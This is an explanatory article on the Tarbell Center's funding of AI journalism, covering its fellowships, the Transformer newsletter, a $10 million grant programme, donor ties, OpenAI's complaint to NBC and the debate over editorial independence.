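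Residencies give senior writers time to study AI. Nathaniel Popper, a former technology correspondent at The New York Times, spent six months researching the subject and planning possible projects, then joined Bloomberg as an editor. Yi-Ling Liu, previously China editor of Rest of World, used a 2025 residency to cover AI in China. The Center hoped to support eight such journalists a year by 2027.

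Transformer, which grew out of Shakeel Hashim's residency, differs from the other programmes because Tarbell publishes it directly, without a host newsroom's editors. It had just over 6,000 subscribers in September 2025. The Center wanted to reach 40,000, chiefly decision-makers in government and industry, with a staff of five. Charbel-Raphael Segerie, commenting on the Center's Manifund page, called Transformer "critical epistemic infrastructure for the community". "The community" probably meant people who work on AI safety, in which case some of Transformer's most appreciative readers are outside its main intended audience.

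The largest expansion came in October 2026. Tani (2026), in *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism*, reported that the Center would spend $10 million by the end of 2027 on grants to newsrooms and other ambitious reporting projects. Roush (2026), in *Tarbell Center offers $10M in grants for AI journalism*, published the details the next day. The first $480,000 went to "Machine Gods", a twice-weekly video show that Kevin Roose and Casey Newton, former hosts of the podcast Hard Fork, make in partnership with NPR. Another $250,000 went to NPR's Power and Influence team for reporting on AI, money and politics.

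Both hosts already had ties to the Center. Roose had spoken at the fellowship, and Newton's newsletter, Platformer, was listed as a 2025 host for fellows.

A year earlier, the Center had planned a $500,000 pilot of institutional grants for 2026, but the first two awards alone exceeded that. The Media Copilot's *Tarbell Center pledges $10 million for AI journalism by end of 2027* (2026) puts the Center's previous giving at about $400,000 over four years. That figure must refer only to grants, because stipends for the 2025 class alone would probably have cost more. Most new awards will be between $50,000 and $500,000, though the Center may give selected projects several million dollars.

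At 2027-28 rates, the money for "Machine Gods" would pay four to six fellows. An established show can reach a large audience immediately, while a fellow may take years. But Roose and Newton were already among the best-known journalists covering AI, so it is harder to argue that they would have been doing something else without the grant. Supporters of the grant have to argue that it made the show better or more widely available, and the Center can point out that the show is free to watch. Marcus Abramovitch, a small donor, worried in 2025 that Tarbell wanted to grow extremely quickly and had not been especially cost-effective, though he admitted he had not done many calculations.

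More than $9 million of the pledge remained after the first two awards. The Center's priorities for this money include investigations of AI companies and their lobbying, as well as coverage of AI's "transformative potential" and its effects on jobs. Newsrooms and media ventures can apply for the current round until December 11, 2026.

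## The dispute over funding and editorial independence

Nearly all of the Tarbell Center's funding comes from donors who worry about where AI is heading. Since late 2025, critics have argued that this funding compromises the journalism Tarbell supports. Crosson responds that a firewall keeps the donors, and Tarbell itself, out of decisions about what fellows report.

### The donors

The Center received $25,993,457 between 2022 and 2026, according to Manifund's database of AI safety grants. Coefficient Giving provided $23.1 million (89%) in five grants. Jaan Tallinn, who co-founded Skype and the Future of Life Institute, gave $2.1 million. The EA Infrastructure Fund gave $593,334, and the Future of Life Institute gave $150,000. These four donors account for 99.8% of the total, and all have ties to effective altruism.

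Manifund compiles its figures from public sources, and the total is probably slightly low. The Civic Tech Field Guide, a directory of technology projects, lists several donors that the database omits, including ACX Grants and the Robert and Virginia Shiller Foundation. The Center reports gifts in broad bands. In November 2025 the Washington Examiner gave the band as $100,000 to $1 million each for the Future of Life Institute and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, through which Tallinn donates. This fits the database's figure for the Institute but is harder to reconcile with the $1.3 million the database lists from Tallinn before a further grant in September 2026. Some of that money may have arrived after the article or by another route.

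The total also includes $28,650, about a tenth of one percent of Tarbell's recorded funding, that six donors gave through Manifund's site. The Center returned the money in September 2026 and stopped fundraising there because Manifund had decided to hire Caroline Ellison, as Crosson (2026) explained in a note on the site. Ellison had run Alameda Research, the trading firm at the centre of the FTX fraud.

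NYU Ethics and Journalism's *Ethically Navigating Editorial Relationships with Newsroom Donors* warns newsrooms that conflicts can be especially problematic when they have a single large donor, as Tarbell does. Finding other donors would reduce that dependence, but Marcus Abramovitch, who gave Tarbell $7,500, objected to the Center's "trying very hard for non-OP dollars" (OP is Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving) and called this a sort of tragedy of the commons. His objection makes sense if the other donors would have given their money to the same cause anyway. For the same reason, more donors from within the movement would do little for Tarbell's independence.

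### OpenAI's complaint to NBC News

A Tarbell fellow joined NBC News in September 2025. The next month NBC published the fellow's story about OpenAI's legal threats against nonprofits critical of it. The Future of Life Institute was one of the organisations in the story.

OpenAI complained to NBC in private. Tani later reported that the company was frustrated about who had paid for the reporting rather than the reporting itself. Its representatives pointed out that Tarbell had paid the fellow and that the Future of Life Institute was one of Tarbell's funders. NBC quietly updated the story to disclose the connection.

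The Examiner published its article on the fellowship in November. It mentioned NBC's disclosure but not OpenAI's complaint, and argued that donors were paying to insert reporters who amplified their concerns. Crosson replied that fellows and their newsrooms had "complete autonomy from Tarbell", and that the Center supported journalism "from a wide range of perspectives".

Tani revealed the complaint in Semafor on December 7. He noted that the Examiner's piece had appeared around the time Semafor began asking about Tarbell. He seemed to hint that this was no coincidence but offered no evidence of coordination. OpenAI declined to comment.

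Crosson was more combative this time. He repeated that Tarbell had a strict firewall and "never directs coverage, assignments, or angles". He accused OpenAI of trying to discredit independent reporting instead of addressing what the reporter had found. An executive at one of Tarbell's partner outlets agreed and told Tani that OpenAI was looking for a conspiracy when it should have examined itself.

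Crosson's statement to Semafor defended the reporting, which OpenAI had not attacked, and did not address the missing disclosure. He had a point, since Tani did not mention any factual error that OpenAI had identified. But an accurate story can still need a disclosure, and NBC evidently decided that this one did.

Tani acknowledged that newsrooms short of money would find it hard to turn down keen young reporters, and that the fellows had done good work. But Tani thought editors should hesitate to take journalists paid by an organisation with an ideological position on such a big story when trust in the media was at a record low. Tani also saw the arrangement as part of a wider loosening of standards, in which publishers take a cut of sales of products they recommend and podcast hosts read out advertisements. A media ethics specialist declined to give Tani an opinion because of ties to one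 of the organisations involved.

### Whether a firewall is enough

Tarbell's firewall is conventional for nonprofit news. The Institute for Nonprofit News' *Sample Editorial Independence Policy*, which many American newsrooms adopt, requires a firewall between coverage decisions and all sources of revenue. It also lets a newsroom take donations for coverage of a particular topic if the newsroom keeps editorial control. Donors often have an interest in the subject being covered. Proof News, which uses the policy, lists among its supporters on its *Donors* page DuckDuckGo, a search engine that competes with Google, and a programme of the Omidyar Network that promotes "responsible technology".

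The best argument against relying on the firewall comes from *$7,600 Per Doomer Dispatch*, an otherwise polemical article that the website Dossier published in June 2026. The title refers to the average amount that Tarbell's grants pay per article. Dossier argued that a funder who chooses which reporters to support doesn't need to edit their stories, and it did not claim that anyone at Tarbell does so. A panel of judges scores applications for reporting grants, and Tarbell's staff decide when the judges disagree. Applicants can also read what the Center is looking for and shape their proposals to fit.

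This selection effect is strongest in the reporting grants, because the Center chooses the individual stories. Its published priorities favour some kinds of story. According to *Tarbell Center opens grants for AI reporting* (Roush, 2025), the Center was particularly interested in leading AI companies and "potential harms" in August 2025. The six focus areas listed in June 2026 begin with "accountability reporting on frontier AI companies" and no longer mention harms. None is specifically about AI's benefits, though a reporter could propose an explainer on medical research. Over the same period, the maximum grant rose from $15,000 to $20,000.

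Tarbell has less control in the fellowship. Editors choose their fellow and assign the stories, so a donor who wanted a particular article would have no obvious way to get it. But Tarbell draws up the shortlist, and for the 2025 class, which included the NBC fellow, it openly preferred people concerned about the risks of AI. Although Tarbell dropped that preference from its next call for applications, it is better evidence of a selection effect than anything the Examiner or Dossier cited, and neither mentioned it.

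Tarbell's defenders can reply that every funder and editor is selective, and that a newspaper hiring a technology reporter also has preferences, yet nobody calls the result an influence operation. Sawyer Bernath describes funding work that Tarbell's staff disagree with, which suggests they are aware of the danger. But a newspaper's editor has to fill many beats and answer for all of them, whereas Tarbell recruits for one subject with money from people who have strong views about it.

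NBC took on a fellow just before its layoffs, and the two sides also draw opposite conclusions from that. The Examiner saw a structural advantage for the donors' concerns, while a donor would see reporting that would not otherwise exist. Both are right, because the more difference the fellowship makes, the more it changes what newsrooms cover, even with a rule against directing stories.

### What readers learn about the money

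The NBC case also exposed a practical weakness in the firewall. Tarbell knows who its donors are and could notice when one appears in a fellow's story, but it is not supposed to see the story before publication. So the fellow and the fellow's editor have to check the donor list themselves. In this case, either nobody checked or nobody thought the connection was worth mentioning.

NYU Ethics and Journalism recommends that a donor-funded newsroom disclose its funding at the foot of every article and summarize or link to its independence policy. Tarbell's equivalent on grant-funded stories is a note that the Center supported the work. Dossier objected that most readers have never heard of the Tarbell Center and scroll past the note. Its claim that readers have "no way of knowing" about the funding is hard to reconcile with its complaint about a note that discloses it. The more reasonable criticism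 is that the note names an intermediary without identifying its funders.

NBC's disclosure went further by naming the Future of Life Institute. Naming it was right because it appeared in the story, but it has provided only 0.6% of Tarbell's recorded funding. Readers of a critical story about OpenAI might reasonably also want to know about Coefficient Giving, which has ties to OpenAI's rival Anthropic, according to Tani. A note naming the largest donor and any donor mentioned in the story would cover both.

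The Center does better on publishing its donors' names. The Institute for Nonprofit News' *Sample Donor & Financial Transparency Language* commits a newsroom to naming everyone who gives $5,000 or more a year and to avoiding anonymous donations. Tarbell's policy is a little looser, since it refuses anonymous gifts only above $10,000, but the difference hardly matters when the largest donor is well known and has given $23 million.

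Some people in nonprofit journalism think the concern is excessive. Sharene Azmi, communications director at the Institute for Nonprofit News, told the Columbia Journalism Review that people used to say the same about advertisers and that the industry had been dealing with the problem for years. The comparison is only a partial defense of Tarbell. Readers can see an advertisement, and a newspaper that offends one advertiser usually has others, while Tarbell would struggle to replace Coefficient Giving.

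### Whether the coverage leans

The Examiner bases its argument that the money affects coverage on its review of articles by the 2025 class. It does not say how many articles the reviewers read, whether they covered all 16 fellows, or how they judged a story positive or negative, so a reader could not repeat the review. The review also did not compare the fellows with other AI reporters, so it cannot show whether the fellows were unusually critical or wrote what their newsrooms were publishing at the time. Tani described the press in general as having grown wary of AI.

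The list of topics isn't clear evidence of the donors' influence either. It includes cheating with AI, bigotry in AI models and risks to private data. These are common subjects in technology reporting and have little to do with human extinction, the concern that the Examiner attributes to effective altruists. The article also cites research showing that negative headlines attract more readers. That finding weakens the article's case, because it gives every newsroom a reason to run critical stories about AI, whoever pays the reporter.

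A fair test would take all the AI stories that several host newsrooms published during a placement, remove the bylines, and ask people who didn't know which were by fellows to rate how negative they were. If the fellows' stories were noticeably more negative than their colleagues' on similar subjects, that would support the Examiner. It would still leave open whether Tarbell had picked sceptical people or editors had given newcomers a particular kind of assignment. Until someone runs such a test, the evidence supports only the weaker claim that fellows write a good deal about safety and regulation, which is roughly what one would expect of reporters Tarbell trained in those subjects.

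### Money from AI companies

AI companies pay newsrooms too. In July 2026 OpenAI promised the American Journalism Project, which funds nonprofit local news, another $5 million, plus $3 million in technology credits, over two years. OpenAI had committed $5 million in cash and $5 million in credits in 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI renews $5M bet on local news*. Under the first deal, 31 of the more than 50 organisations the project supports received direct grants.

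OpenAI also backs an AI programme at the Lenfest Institute for Journalism, which has supported the Philadelphia Inquirer and the Seattle Times, among others. Microsoft supports the programme too. ProPublica took on two AI engineers through it, but Lenfest and the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation funded those posts. Axios disclosed at the end of its article that it has a deal with OpenAI, which helps pay for its expansion into new cities.

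In these arrangements, as in Tarbell's, an outside party with an interest in AI pays for staff or services at newsrooms that cover it. But OpenAI's grants to the American Journalism Project mainly help newsrooms build tools for fundraising, translation and data analysis, while Tarbell pays for the reporting on AI itself. By that measure, Tarbell funds the coverage more directly and needs a stronger firewall.

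OpenAI's interest is more direct, however. It sells the technology that the newsrooms are learning to depend on, and newspapers including The New York Times are suing it for copyright infringement. An editor whose translation tool runs on free credits from OpenAI has a reason to stay on good terms with the company, even if nobody there mentions a story. The American Journalism Project's *Gift Acceptance Policy* allows corporate money but requires philanthropy to protect editorial independence "both real and perceived". By that standard, OpenAI's grants and Tarbell's are both a problem, because they can make newsrooms look less independent. Since OpenAI funds newsrooms itself, it can hardly object in principle to other interested parties doing so, though its complaint to NBC could still be right.

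### Ties between funders and the people they fund

The Poynter Institute, which trains journalists and promotes press ethics, released a toolkit for this kind of problem in November 2026. Editor and Publisher's *Poynter releases new conflict of interest guidelines for journalism funders* explains that a foundation's donors, staff and board members often have deep ties to organisations covered by the newsrooms it supports. Poynter argues that these ties put editorial independence and public trust at risk when the funder has no clear policy on them, though it does not regard the ties as wrong in themselves. It supplies a model policy that funders can adapt.

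Tarbell's firewall is meant to prevent donors from dictating stories. The ties Poynter refers to can matter even when nobody dictates anything, and Tarbell has several. Dossier describes Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune supports Coefficient Giving, as a major shareholder in Anthropic, which fellows write about. Naina Bajekal, who answered Tani's questions for Coefficient Giving, is a former executive editor of Time, which has hosted four fellows.

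The Center also has a tie to one of its grantees. Creative Writing News, a site for writers, lists Casey Newton among the judges for Tarbell's reporting grants. Newton's show "Machine Gods" received the first award from the Center's $10 million programme. The reporting grants are a separate programme, and there is no sign that Newton had any part in the decision. But Newton had helped the Center award grants before receiving a large one, and a funder following Poynter's advice would want a published rule for such cases.

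Coefficient Giving's published *Conflict of Interest Policy* for its own staff acknowledges that many of them are involved in, or personally close to, organisations that benefit from its grants. It says the aim is to handle these connections openly and fairly. The policy covers the decision to fund Tarbell, not Tarbell's own choice of journalists.

### Transformer and Nvidia's chief executive

The firewall is hardest to explain for Transformer, because Tarbell publishes it and Coefficient Giving is its main funder. Transformer's *Editorial standards and ethics* says that funders neither choose nor review its stories and that its work does not represent the Center's views. It also states some core beliefs, including that AI may soon transform society and could pose serious risks. Staff may not own shares in individual companies they cover, and reporters may not cover an AI company that employs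 their spouse. Transformer discloses its funding when it writes about a funder, but the rules do not require disclosure when it writes about a company in which a funder has invested or about that company's competitors.

On November 9, 2026, Transformer called for Jensen Huang, chief executive of the leading AI chipmaker Nvidia, to resign. In *Jensen Huang should resign*, Hashim (2026) argued that Huang had misled the public about an affair with someone who had until recently been an executive at one of Nvidia's large customers. US officials reportedly suspected this person of spying for China, which Huang has disputed. Hashim thought the conflict of interest and the misleading statements were reason enough to resign even if the suspicion was false. The editorial also mentioned Nvidia's opposition to chip export controls.

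Hashim's main argument was about corporate conduct and did not depend on any view of AI risk, though a critic could fairly object that donors who want more caution about AI were paying for a campaign against one of the industry's most powerful executives. People outside the AI safety movement reached conclusions similar to Hashim's. After Huang stepped down, George (2026), in *What a tiny chorus of the 'Bring Back Jensen' tech bros gets wrong*, opposed his return, as did Sonnenfeld, Henriques and Tian (2026), in *Why Jensen Huang Should Not Be Reinstated as Nvidia's CEO*. Nvidia still reinstated him on November 23, NPR reported in *Trump claims credit as Jensen Huang returns to Nvidia* (2026).

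The editorial had no note about funding, and Transformer's rules did not require one, since Nvidia is not a funder. In the same rules, Transformer promises anyone it criticises a chance to respond before publication. Hashim quoted public statements by Huang and Nvidia but did not say whether Transformer had contacted them.

The problem is larger for the fellowship, because Crosson asks newsrooms to trust that Tarbell fellows arrive without an agenda, while the organisation paying the fellows also publishes opinions about companies they may cover. Transformer's disclaimer is clear, but few readers of NBC or Bloomberg will see it. Crosson could make the separation more convincing by making Transformer an independent organisation, as he did with Talos.
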